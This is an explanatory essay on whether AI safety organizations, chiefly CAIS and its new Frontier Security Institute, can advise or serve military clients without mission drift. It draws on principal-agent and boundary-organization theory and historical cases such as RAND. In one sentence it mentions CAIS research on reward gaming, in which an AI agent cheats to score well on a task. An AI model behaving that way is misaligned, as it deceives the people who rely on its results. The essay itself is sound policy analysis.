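# Can an AI safety organization serve defense clients without mission drift?

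## What counts as an AI safety organization, a defense client and mission drift

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Researchers and donors founded most AI safety organizations to study these dangers and to press developers and governments to reduce them. Some of these organizations now also advise military and intelligence agencies, test AI models for them or sell them models. Critics fear that this work leads to mission drift, in which an organization keeps its name and charter but gradually comes to serve the agency's aims instead of its own. Supporters answer that armed forces will use advanced AI anyway, and will use it worse without advice from people who study how it fails.

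### The Frontier Security Institute

On June 2, 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, announced the Frontier Security Institute (FSI), a new organization in Washington, D.C. CAIS wrote the statement on extinction risk from AI that more than 700 researchers and public figures have signed. Its press release, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), described FSI as a "translation layer" between the developers of frontier AI (the most capable current models) and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. FSI would begin with the security of advanced models, how operators test and use them, and AI's effect on geopolitical stability.

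Frontier Security Institute's leaders come from government and defense research. Isaac "Ike" Harris, the executive director, spent 23 years as a Navy surface warfare officer, commanded a destroyer and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, is a former acting Secretary of Commerce. Aaron Frank, the director of research, came from RAND, a research organization that has worked for the US military since the 1940s. The institute has since named 14 fellows as advisers, including former CIA analysts and three more people from RAND. The fellows' short biographies on the institute's list include no roles at AI safety organizations, though one fellow, JC Herz, has tested AI and autonomous systems for the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA for more than 20 years.

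A preview of FSI's website from May 2026, just before the launch, listed four programs under *Research*, though some details may have changed since. One would collect findings from rival AI companies, remove the companies' names and pass a synthesis to federal officials. Another, with the data and testing company Scale AI, would build a framework for evaluating models against particular national security uses, taking the Pentagon's purchasing and testing procedures into account. The other two planned programs were research on AI and nuclear deterrence, and a week-long course with George Mason University for federal policymakers.

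CAIS pays for this, according to *The Team*, another page of the preview. On that page, FSI called itself an "independently governed affiliate" with its own leadership and editorial standards, but it listed four executives and no outside board. CAIS's statements suggest a closer relationship. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said that FSI "extends our mission", and CAIS put its new president, Devin Kim, in charge of its growing engagement with the national security community. On present evidence, FSI's independence is only a promise about leadership and editing, and its only declared funder is CAIS, its parent organization.

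None of these announcements mentions a defense contract or grant, and it would be wrong to assume one. FSI claimed in *Built for the decisions that actually get made* to have "no contracting incentive". Paid work is still possible under the model it described, since Pelter's duties include contracting and fellows may take on acquisition support and advisory work for federal partners.

The purposes of CAIS and the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) partly overlap. CAIS says in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* that it aims to reduce such risks through safety research, training researchers and advocating for safety standards. When FSI announced its fellows, it said it aims to help officials protect advanced models from theft and sabotage, field AI they can trust, and gain ground on America's rivals. Protecting models from theft plainly serves both purposes, because a thief could strip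 out a model's safeguards. Helping officials field AI they trust serves CAIS's purpose only if some evaluations keep a system out of service. Gaining ground on rivals is a national aim, and showing that it reduces societal-scale risk requires a further argument about what would happen if a rival led. FSI called AI safety "the larger mission" in its preview, but its *Frequently asked questions* also described its mandate as distinct from its parent's.

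### Who counts as a client

An AI safety organization is a body whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI. That covers nonprofits such as CAIS, companies such as Anthropic that give safety as their reason for existing, specialist evaluators, and government institutes such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. An organization with that stated purpose counts whatever its merits. Anthropic counts, for example, even though CAIS's *Newsroom* includes an item headed "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company". FSI is a borderline case on its own, but it is relevant here because CAIS founded and funds it.

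A defense client is a military or intelligence body that uses an organization's work, whether or not it pays. AI safety organizations deal with such clients in four main ways, and the type of relationship affects who chooses the question and what the organization loses by refusing.

The loosest tie to a defense agency is unpaid advice. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the danger of AI agents taking power from people, advertised for a *National Security Expert* to develop recommendations for the national security community and argue for them. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national security practitioners. In *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*, IST staff members Verman and Karlen (2026) reported on the discussion that followed. These advisers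 choose their own subjects. The agency can ignore them, and if they annoy it, they lose access but no income.

With a research grant, the agency pays for a line of inquiry. The researcher usually frames the question and publishes the answer, but has to frame the next question so that the agency will fund it too. The agency has more control under a contract for testing or studies, because it orders a defined product, often sets the terms of the test and may control who reads the result.

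Selling models is a different business because the safety organization becomes a vendor whose income grows with military use. DefenseScoop quoted a US defense official on the department's prototyping work with frontier AI companies, in which the department itself assesses the models' opportunities and risks. The seller's influence lies mainly in its terms of use. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* recounts how Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over autonomous weapons through those terms.

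Much of the debate about mission drift is about money, so it often doesn't distinguish clients who pay from clients who only use the work. CAIS pays for FSI's work, and the agencies read it. An agency that pays nothing cannot cut a budget, but it can withhold data, meetings and clearances, which would harm an organization that exists to be useful to it. There is some evidence that close contact alone changes an organization. In *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014) examined the services and beneficiaries that nonprofits named in their mission statements, and found that the statements of an organization's partners predicted later changes in its own. They studied ordinary nonprofits and the wording of missions, so for defense work the result is only a warning, but it applies even to organizations that think they are safe because they take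 no defense money.

The US military has funded some outside research organizations for decades. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body that a university, nonprofit or company runs for a long-term government sponsor. *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, traces these centers to the Second World War, when the military needed specialists it could not employ directly because of limits on government salaries and hiring. By 1996 eight agencies were funding 39 of them. GAO's *Defense Research and Development* (1995) names RAND, MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Lincoln Laboratory among those that the Defense Department sponsored. In exchange for steady money and close access, the centers accept limits on outside work and rules on conflicts of interest. In a 2026 proposal, the Federation of American Scientists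 cited those limits to argue that FFRDCs should benchmark frontier AI, since a center that does not depend on developers' money has no stake in how officials classify their models. FSI is not an FFRDC and has no declared government sponsor, but the centers are relevant to its case because they have faced the same pressures for some eighty years, with auditors reviewing them.

### A definition of drift that can fail

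Scholars of nonprofits use the term "mission drift" loosely. Tremblay Boire (2014) treats it as a shift away from an organization's formal goals and, following earlier work, lists funders, staff or volunteers, and changes in government policy as possible triggers. Grimes, Williams and Zhao's *Anchors Aweigh*, which offers a theory for organizations of every kind, defines drift as a break that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they think it is.

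The perception-based definition of mission drift suits a company that could lose customers, but it works badly for defense work because outsiders cannot notice a break with the mission in work they never see. Under that definition, an organization could also end its drift through good publicity, without changing anything it does. A testable definition has to rest on conduct. Mission drift here means a lasting shift of an organization's work away from its stated purpose, visible in its spending, its research agenda, its findings or the work it refuses.

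Under that definition, a single odd project is not a lasting shift, though several years of them may be. The stated purpose has to be the one in force before the client arrived, because organizations can rewrite their missions. Grimes and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which did so after critics accused it of straying from its old one. The purpose must also be narrow enough that an organization could stray from it. In August 1996, GAO's second report titled *Federally Funded R&D Centers* warned that overly broad mission statements could let the defense centers spread beyond their proper scope. "Societal-scale risks" has something of the same weakness, since a great deal of military analysis would fit under it.

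**Share of spending** is the easiest indicator to check, because most American charities file a public tax return every year. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million from the 2024 return of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. For CAIS in the same year, Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists revenue of $10.2 million and an operating budget of $7.2 million, with no single funder supplying half the money or more. Those figures are a baseline from before FSI existed. The things to watch in later returns are how much CAIS spends on FSI and whether government money appears in either body's accounts.

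Spending totals can mislead, though. In microfinance, the business of lending small sums to the poor, scholars have taken rising loan sizes as a sign that lenders were moving toward richer clients, but loan sizes would also rise if poor borrowers repaid their first loans and took larger ones. The broadest statistical test of drift and funding, *Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory* (Bullock, 2022), used a random sample of 8,359 tax returns from 961 American charities and found no evidence that government funding or commercial revenue is associated with more drift. This is evidence against a simple rule that public money corrupts, but it is much weaker evidence about defense work, because a random sample of charities will contain few that depend on military contracts, and tax returns don't show whether an organization has softened its conclusions.

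**The research agenda** is better evidence of drift. In 2026 CAIS published work on political manipulation by AI, on measures of pleasure and pain in AI systems and, in September, on "reward gaming", in which an AI agent cheats to score well on a task. It had also worked on rivalry between states well before it founded FSI. Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. A new CAIS paper on deterrence would therefore be weak evidence of drift. The evidence would be much stronger if work like the reward-gaming study became rare while papers on deterrence multiplied.

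Drift in **the content of findings** would do the most harm, and an outsider can judge it only by comparing the findings with the organization's earlier positions or with the conclusions of organizations without that client on the same question. FSI's preview gave mixed evidence on this. In *For National Security Leaders*, FSI told officials that AI adoption and American strategic advantage are "mutually reinforcing". In *For AI Researchers*, it offered researchers a channel to the decisions about how AI gets fielded "or whether it does". An FSI evaluation advising an agency against fielding a system would show that FSI meant "or whether it does" seriously. CAIS has been blunt about Anthropic in public, and equal bluntness about a defense agency would be good evidence that the client had not captured it.

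**Work refused** is the hardest indicator to observe, since organizations seldom announce what they turn down. It is probably also the most informative, because an organization gives something up when it refuses work. CAIS has at least published a standard in the guiding principles of its *Research Projects*: it does not pursue research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general. Agencies that want to field AI quickly will ask for help that comes close to what this standard rules out. FSI could state in advance whether it applies its parent's rule to such requests.

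None of these indicators separates drift from a deliberate change of strategy. The test is whether the people with authority over the organization decided on the change, announced it and gave reasons that others could dispute. The founding of FSI passes this test. CAIS announced it as a major expansion, and Hendrycks gave the reason that frontier AI has become a national security technology. Grimes and colleagues add that departing from its image can help an organization adapt, if its leaders handle the departure well. A change made openly can still be unwise. If CAIS's board voted to turn it into a weapons consultancy, CAIS would have given up its purpose without drifting.

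### The case for serving defense clients, and the case against

The argument for serving defense clients is that armed forces and intelligence agencies are likely to put AI to some of its most dangerous uses, and they are deciding how to do so now. In *Beyond Export Controls*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that policymakers are pressing the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly, and that these agencies face questions ranging from office software to doctrine for fully autonomous weapons. A safety organization that stays away leaves those questions to vendors and to AI enthusiasts within the agencies.

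Access is part of the same argument, since some failures only show up in classified settings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialized areas, where the developers may lack the data or the expertise. The government is also short of expertise. In *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, FSI gave this shortage as one of three reasons for its existence. The others were that antitrust law keeps AI companies from sharing findings directly, and that the companies cannot speak publicly about competitors' capabilities or about threats their own systems reveal. The shortage of expertise is harder to dispute than the antitrust point, which is overstated because the Frontier Model Forum exists partly so that its members can share safety information.

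The usual argument against serving defense clients is about money. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, reports that government sources supplied nearly a third of American nonprofits' revenue in 2021–2023, and argues that relying heavily on them shifts organizations from their founding purposes toward complying with official mandates. Donors have an interest in that conclusion, and Bullock's tax data do not support it for charities in general.

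A better argument for expecting mission drift does not depend on money. An AI safety organization has a small staff, so each urgent request it accepts from a defense client displaces something it would otherwise have studied. It hires people who understand the client, and they bring the client's priorities with them. It cannot publish much of what it learns, so outsiders are less able to check its judgment. Its reputation also lends credibility to systems whose use it does not control. If its advice mainly helps agencies adopt AI faster, the organization may add to the risks it was founded to reduce, even if all of that advice is sound.

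Supporters assume that the agency will sometimes change course because of what the organization finds, while critics assume that the organization will change first. Who is right in a given case depends a good deal on whether the organization can deliver an unwelcome finding or turn down a request and still have the money, staff and access to keep working.

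## Answering to two sides: what boundary organization research says

An organization with a single client has nobody to turn to when that client dislikes a finding. In *Between Politics and Science*, David Guston (2000) argued that answering to a second party can help. He studied the offices through which American politicians fund and oversee science, and concluded that a body answering to both scientists and politicians can be stable because it needs resources from each and so has to satisfy both. If he is right, an AI safety organization with a defense client should worry less about having that client than about who else can hold it to account.

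### Delegation and the problem of checking

The theory starts from principal-agent theory, the economists' account of delegation. A principal needs a task done but cannot do it, so an agent, who knows more about the work, carries it out. Guston had applied this to research funding in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996), which opens with "The problem of science policy is the problem of delegation." Politicians cannot do research, so they pay scientists to do it and then struggle to find out whether they got what they wanted.

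This difficulty dates back to at least the 1880s, when a commission of Congress examined the government's four main scientific agencies. John Wesley Powell, the geologist who ran one of them, testified that Congress could not control scientific work by law because researchers constantly had to modify it. Another scientist complained that a congressman "whose brain is not more than two kitten power" could kick a survey office around. Both men argued that Congress should leave scientists alone because it understood their work less well than they did.

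This gap causes problems both before and after the principal hires an agent. Before hiring, the principal may pick the wrong agent, which economists call adverse selection. Guston's example is a patient who knows no medicine and prefers a doctor with a pleasant but useless elixir to one with a painful treatment that works. After hiring, the principal cannot easily tell whether the agent is still pursuing the principal's goals or its own, a problem known as moral hazard.

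A defense agency choosing someone to test AI models faces adverse selection, the risk of picking the wrong evaluator. An official under orders to field a system quickly may well prefer an evaluator who rarely recommends delay. The donors behind an AI safety organization have more to fear from moral hazard, because they gave money to reduce harm from AI and cannot watch how the staff spend their time. For donors, mission drift is largely a moral hazard problem.

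For about three decades after the Second World War, American politicians dealt with moral hazard in science mainly by trusting scientists. According to Guston's essay *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), in Issues in Science and Technology, they assumed that scientists would police their own honesty and that basic research would turn into useful products by itself. That trust broke down in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the government turned to monitoring and incentives. For example, it set up an office to oversee investigations of scientific misconduct after members of Congress lost patience with informal self-regulation.

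Principals can cheat too. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, note that a principal may have reasons to withhold some of what it promised, a possibility often missing from the literature. A defense agency would be cheating in this way if it offered data and clearances and then held them back. Braun and Guston also describe a game in which the principal either trusts or monitors and the agent either complies or does not. No pair of choices is stable. If the principal trusts, the agent gains by slacking, and once the agent slacks, the principal gains by monitoring. The agent then complies, and the principal sees little reason to keep monitoring. Cooperation can last if the two expect to deal with each other for a long time, and an intermediary can help.

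### An agent with two principals

Guston's intermediary is the boundary organization. He took from sociologists of science the view that no fixed line separates science from politics, and that people keep redrawing it. For example, whether a test result shows that a weapon is safe enough to use is partly a question of measurement and partly one of policy. A boundary organization negotiates such questions internally and settles them case by case.

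*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for a boundary organization. First, it helps produce things that both sides can use for their own purposes, which sociologists call boundary objects. Second, people from both sides take part in its work, often with professionals who mediate between them. Third, it has a distinct line of accountability to each side. The report compares the organization to someone who stands between two slippery slopes and slides down neither because they are "tethered to both".

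In *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, Guston (1999) applies this idea to the Office of Technology Transfer at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. In the late 1970s, members of Congress suspected that scientists were contributing too little to a weakening economy. Laws passed in 1980 and 1986 shifted the rights to inventions from the government toward the institutions and scientists that made them. The NIH office then employed lawyers and licensing specialists, who helped the agency's scientists patent their inventions and license them to companies.

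Patents were useful to both scientists and politicians. Scientists could use them to claim priority for a discovery, earn royalties and make contacts in industry. Politicians could count patents, licenses and royalty income as evidence that public money had produced something. The office served as an agent of both groups. As part of their routine work on each invention, its staff dealt with the question of how commercial a government laboratory should be.

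This case suits the theory well because more patents pleased everyone. A defense agency and AI safety researchers also agree on many things, such as protecting models from theft. But if a test suggests that the agency should not field a system it wants, no report can please both sides, and the theory does not predict which will prevail.

Guston's measure of success can also miss a change in mission. On his account, a boundary organization succeeds when it pleases both sets of principals. It could do that while its work moved a long way from its founding purpose, as long as both principals moved with it or failed to notice. Something like this may have happened in American universities, which set up their own technology transfer offices. *Dockets Deals and Sagas*, a study of such offices, cites a survey from 2000 in which all but 10 of 142 universities had begun formal technology transfer.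 The study treats the offices as important players in building a hybrid research mission that mixes commercial and academic rules. A mission can thus change while relations between the two sides stay calm. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the universities chose the change openly, and the principals' satisfaction is not evidence either way.

An organization that satisfies both sides can still be shut down. The Office of Technology Assessment, which analyzed technical questions for Congress, answered to both Democrats and Republicans on its governing board and on the committees that used its reports. Guston and colleagues credit this dual accountability with keeping its work neutral. The new Republican Congress still abolished it in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline. The office's neutrality seems to have been real, but one election gave control of its whole budget to legislators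 who had higher priorities.

The Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, is a closer parallel to an evaluator working between parties that distrust each other. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry were fighting over emissions standards, and neither could rely on the other's science. They agreed to fund the institute equally, at about $3 million each. The sponsors approve appointments to its board, which then acts independently. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee commissions the research, and a separate committee reviews each study and writes a critique, which the institute publishes alongside the results.

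In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found its research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. The reviewers advised it to improve its relationship with its sponsors, find new ones outside the car industry and relax its insistence on balanced funding. Keeping an equal distance from both sides had protected the quality of the research but made it somewhat less useful, and the reviewers' advice would loosen the balance that boundary organization theory relies on.

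Accountability is concrete in the better cases. In the American High Plains, county agricultural educators carry research from universities to farmers. An elected local committee can recommend hiring or firing them, and the university, their employer, decides, so either side can put an educator's job at risk. AI safety researchers can criticize an organization or refuse to join it, but they usually cannot dismiss its director or cut its budget. Researchers also lack this power over FSI, a would-be boundary organization.

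### Relevant, believable and fair

An organization accountable to both sides still has to produce something they will use. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) proposes that information needs three qualities before people will act on it. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time. It is credible if they think it meets scientific and technical standards. It is legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and considered the views and interests of the people concerned.

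All three are judgments by an audience, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Each also has a threshold, and an evaluation that is excellent on two counts can still have no effect if it falls below the threshold on the third. Cash and colleagues do not say where these thresholds lie, and they expect them to vary by issue and over time.

Raising one quality can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science. If scientists shut the officials out, the work may look more trustworthy but may not address the decision officials have to make. Inviting more groups can make the process fairer, but it can also change the question so much that it no longer interests the people who asked it.

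Conventional breeding programs at an international maize and wheat center in Mexico excluded farmers because their involvement would have made field trials hard to standardize. The research kept its scientific standing, but without farmers' input, the crops did not suit local conditions and lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as taste and ease of storage. The center has since experimented with ways of involving farmers in breeding.

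Canada's Atlantic fisheries show the opposite failure, which bears more directly on defense work. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the scientific committee that assessed fish stocks was closely tied to the government department that managed the fisheries. Its calculations used catch data from the large offshore fleet. Inshore fishermen were seeing their catches decline, but the process had no comparable way to include their observations. They came to regard the assessments as unfair and unreliable, and the northern cod stock later collapsed. The process had lost legitimacy with the fishermen, and also information, because they had noticed something that the official data missed. The department later opened its assessments to more groups, and early interviews suggested that trust had improved.

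An AI evaluator that works closely with a defense agency could repeat this mistake. The agency would choose the tasks to test and supply the data, which would make the results useful to it. Soldiers who rely on the system, allied forces, and civilians where it operates might know of failures that the tests do not cover but would have no way to report them. In the simplest case that Cash and colleagues describe, one expert advises one decision-maker, and the main difficulty is relevance. Fairness becomes an issue when there are several decision-makers. A defense agency acting alone may therefore see little need for legitimacy, in which case the evaluator would have to attend to it.

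The qualities can reinforce each other. In southwest Nebraska, farmers, state water managers and government scientists built models of a shrinking aquifer together. The farmers and managers asked what would happen if they capped pumping or switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists supplied the modeling and peer review, and local technicians measured the wells. Better local data made the models both more accurate and more relevant. In parts of Texas, where no intermediary had linked these groups, water managers wanted to limit pumping in the late 1990s but had no analysis that could persuade their voters. Supporters of defense work by AI safety organizations hope that access to real users will improve the science, as it did in Nebraska.

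### When the political setting changes

Guston's claim about stability concerns time, but researchers had paid little attention to how boundary organizations fare over many years. *A boundary organization and its changing environment* (Pesch, Huitema and Hisschemöller, 2012) examines this question through the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (MNP, its Dutch initials), which advised policymakers on the environment. The paper covers the ideas behind the agency's founding and two cases in which it gave advice. In both cases, changes in the institutions around the agency forced it to adjust its position between science and politics.

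This is evidence against treating dual accountability as a safeguard that an organization can set up once and then rely on. It does not refute Guston, who expected constant negotiation inside boundary organizations. Pesch and colleagues suggest thinking of them as learning organizations, which would make some adjustment a strength. An agency can change how it deals with ministers and still carry out the same assessments. But an organization that is learning and one that its client is capturing may make the same adjustments at first, so an outsider may struggle to tell which is happening.

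Research councils, the bodies that distribute public money to scientists, have moved further. After the Second World War, scientists' interests came to dominate them, but by 2003 Braun and Guston thought political interests were increasingly capturing them instead. They expected either kind of dominance to eventually upset the relationship and lead the councils to seek a new balance. This is somewhat reassuring over several decades, but an AI safety organization that spent ten years captured by its clients before recovering its balance could miss the period in which governments decide how their forces use AI.

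### How far the evidence carries

Most of this research is about farming, water, fish, climate and pollution. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) acknowledges that the evidence came mostly from single local or national cases, in fairly simple situations, in a few countries of Europe and North America. It also reports little agreement on which ways of organizing the work succeed in which circumstances. The paper's own study, of programs on tropical forests and farming, found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier research had described. A classified test of an AI model would probably be yet another kind.

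Secrecy removes several of the mechanisms that made the successful cases work. The Nebraska models gained trust through peer review and a process that new groups could see and join. A patent could serve both scientists and politicians because both could read it. If only the agency may read an evaluation, safety researchers can't learn from it or check it. They have to judge its credibility by who took part and by the organization's record. Those judgments lag behind the facts, because an organization can keep a good reputation for years after its work declines.

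The two principals in these studies are also seldom as unequal as a defense ministry and a group of safety researchers would be. The Health Effects Institute's two sponsors paid equal shares. County educators answered to a university and an elected committee, both of which had a formal say over their jobs. When one side supplies nearly all the money or data, as in RAND's budget conflict with the Air Force, the other may have no way to counter its influence.

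Having more than one principal may also weaken each one's control over the agent. Checking the agent's work takes effort, so each principal can leave it to the others, and the agent can play them off against each other. Braun and Guston say that having multiple principals is more advantageous for agents and that researchers have discussed this arrangement less often. The extra freedom could let an AI safety organization protect its purpose against a defense client. It could equally let its managers tell donors that the client checks their work, and tell the client that the donors do.

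### How one reward can crowd out another task

An organization can satisfy both principals for years and still shift its work because one kind of work pays better. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how this happens when an agent has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. In their leading example, teachers paid by their students' test scores may work harder on the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't cover. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, gave a business example in which a manager whose bonus depends on short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health.

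The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real organization. Let e₁ be the effort that an organization's staff put into defense work, and e₂ the effort they put into safety research. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for one more unit of each, in money or in standing. The cost of effort is:

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort on a task harder than the last. The number γ (gamma) measures how much the tasks interfere with each other. When γ is above zero, work for the agency makes safety research harder because the same people are already busy.

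The organization does best if it adds effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals the reward for it, a condition that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive for their general model. With this cost function, the condition gives two equations, e₁ + γe₂ = b₁ and e₂ + γe₁ = b₂. Their solution is:

e₁ = (b₁ − γb₂) / (1 − γ²)

e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁) / (1 − γ²)

Raising the reward for defense work reduces safety research, even if the reward for safety research stays the same, because the defense reward has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort.

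| Illustration | γ | Defense reward b₁ | Safety reward b₂ | Defense effort e₁ | Safety effort e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Defense reward rises | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Defense reward doubles | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Safety reward rises in response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Tasks help each other, equal rewards | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
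| Tasks help each other, defense reward rises | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the defense reward rises from 1 to 1.5, safety work halves, though nobody asked for less of it. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so the organization looks busier. Donors can restore the old level of safety research by raising their own reward to 1.25, but only if they notice the decline and can reward the right work. That is hard when safety research produces few countable results, while the agency receives a report on a fixed date.

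Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of defense work is about whether γ is positive or negative. If testing models for an agency teaches the staff things that improve their safety research, γ is negative and a higher defense reward increases both kinds of work. But γ is positive, and the critics are right, if the two share little except staff. The sign probably differs from project to project. Research on how AI agents cheat on tests could serve both purposes, whereas writing a briefing on a rival's military plans would mostly take up time.

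The model also suggests that the form of payment matters more than the amount. A large grant paid regardless of what staff produce does not change what an extra hour on defense work earns, so it does not affect how they divide their time, whereas a modest fee for each report does. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when one task is essential and nobody can measure it, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the other task is easy to measure. In practice, few grants are wholly free of incentives, because an organization that wants its grant renewed will work out what the agency liked last time.

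Another remedy is to limit the competing task. An employer who cannot measure the most important work has good reason to restrict what else the staff do. By this reasoning, donors who cannot judge the quality of safety research should cap the hours spent on defense work instead of trying to outbid the agency. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers can benefit from giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for one job does not draw effort from the other.

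The illustration gives each task its own reward and leaves out bargaining between the people who pay. *Incentives in Common Agency* treats the harder case in which several principals disagree about how the agent should divide its effort. It proposes a form of monitoring under which, given certain attitudes to risk, the principals would coordinate their incentives and the agent would see its tasks as complementary. Donors without security clearances could hardly take part, because they could not monitor the classified half of the work.

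The largest omission is staff who care about the mission. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for some of this, since their agents may enjoy work up to a point and their teachers teach some thinking skills without extra pay. Suppose the staff value safety research for its own sake, as if it carried an extra reward of 0.5. In the illustration, safety effort then starts at 1.33 and falls to 1 when the defense reward rises to 1.5. The loss is still 0.33 units, but that is now a quarter of the safety work instead of half. Committed staff therefore make the loss proportionally smaller but don't prevent it, unless they care enough to set a minimum for safety research and refuse defense work that would cut into it.

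The illustration also holds the staff constant. An organization can use defense money to hire more people, in which case its safety research need not shrink. But the new employees may be less attached to the founding purpose, and their salaries depend on the contract. If the agency cancels it, the managers have to lay them off or find them more defense work.

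## Dependence on a single defense funder

An organization that would have to lay off most of its staff if one agency stopped funding it has reason to please that agency even when nobody asks it to. Sociologists who study lawyers and auditors call the outcome client capture, in which the client's wishes replace the organization's own standards in deciding what it studies or concludes. The idea revises an older view of the professions, in which experts hold the power because their clients cannot judge the work. That view may fit a doctor and a patient, but it fits a corporate law firm less well because a large company employs its own lawyers, knows what it wants and can take its business elsewhere. A defense agency with its own scientists and testers is more like the large company.

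### How capture works without orders

Auditing shows the effect of repeat business clearly, because a company pays the accountants who look for faults in its books and decides whether to rehire them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that Enron later had to correct, and neither firm survived the scandal. Yet Enron supplied well under 2 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen could easily have afforded to lose Enron, but the partners who handled the account had far more at stake. Similarly, an AI safety organization may get a tenth of its income from a defense agency while one of its testing teams gets all of its income from that agency.

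A professional who works for the same client for years also learns to anticipate what it wants. In an address from about 1955, a speaker from RAND described how the Air Force had asked its headquarters staff to list long-range problems for RAND to study. RAND was already studying most of them or had scheduled the work. The overlap showed that RAND understood the Air Force's needs, as the speaker argued, but it would have looked the same if RAND had stopped asking questions that the Air Force would not have thought of.

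People who move between an organization and its clients bring useful knowledge with them, but they also have a reputation to protect on both sides, which makes an unwelcome finding riskier for them personally. Auditors often take jobs at companies they have audited, and in 2002 Congress imposed a one-year wait before they could fill the top financial posts at those companies. At RAND, Air Force officers joined the research teams from the 1950s on, and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who paid for a RAND study of the Vietnam War, later became RAND's president.

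The last step is self-censorship. Carl Builder, who had been an analyst at RAND for 27 years, described it in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume of essays for the partnership's fiftieth anniversary. Researchers with radical ideas had to get past skeptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before they could argue with the Air Force. Builder thought some of the managers' worries about challenging clients were justified. He also recalled that in the 1970s, RAND's advocates of aircraft without pilots called them "remotely piloted vehicles" to try, unsuccessfully, to make the idea easier for Air Force pilots to accept. Changing a name is harmless, but researchers can also soften a conclusion to make it easier to accept, and there will be no record of anyone telling them to do so.

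The same essay contains good evidence against capture. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put new overseas bomber bases, and expected an answer that suited a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's team instead advised basing the bombers to survive a Soviet attack and then retaliate, which would have meant abandoning or hardening many of the overseas bases. The team pressed its case aggressively against strong opposition. An anniversary volume will favor such stories, but a fully captured organization would not have given this advice. Capture is a matter of degree, and one way to estimate it is to compare how RAND fared after a finding its client disliked and after one its client welcomed.

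### The B-70 bomber

RAND began in 1946 as a project at Douglas Aircraft for the Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, and became a separate nonprofit in 1948. Its founders wanted it to choose its own subjects as far as possible, but the Air Force was at first its only client and remained by far the largest into the 1960s.

In the late 1950s the Air Force wanted the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. RAND did not support it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), this especially annoyed some in the Air Force and led to RAND's 1961 budget initially being cut by half, to $7 million. The Defense Department restored the money before sending its own budget to Congress.

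The bomber may have been the last of several Air Force grievances against RAND. As early as 1952, RAND was criticized in an Air Force study for isolating itself from real weapons development. It avoided evaluating weapons and refused to take part in analysis that could lead to a contract for an industrial firm, because judging one company's proposal against another's would have compromised its claim to be unbiased. By the late 1950s, RAND also had poor relations with the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers. The episode is still strong evidence that a dependent adviser can put its funding at risk by expressing an unwelcome view, since the threatened loss was about $7 million out of $14 million.

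RAND escaped that loss because its client answered to someone with different interests. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, wanted to compare weapons by cost and effectiveness. A whole RAND department was working on a new budgeting system for the Defense Department, so McNamara's office had its own reasons to keep RAND intact. An AI safety organization that offended one military service might find a similar protector higher up but could not count on one.

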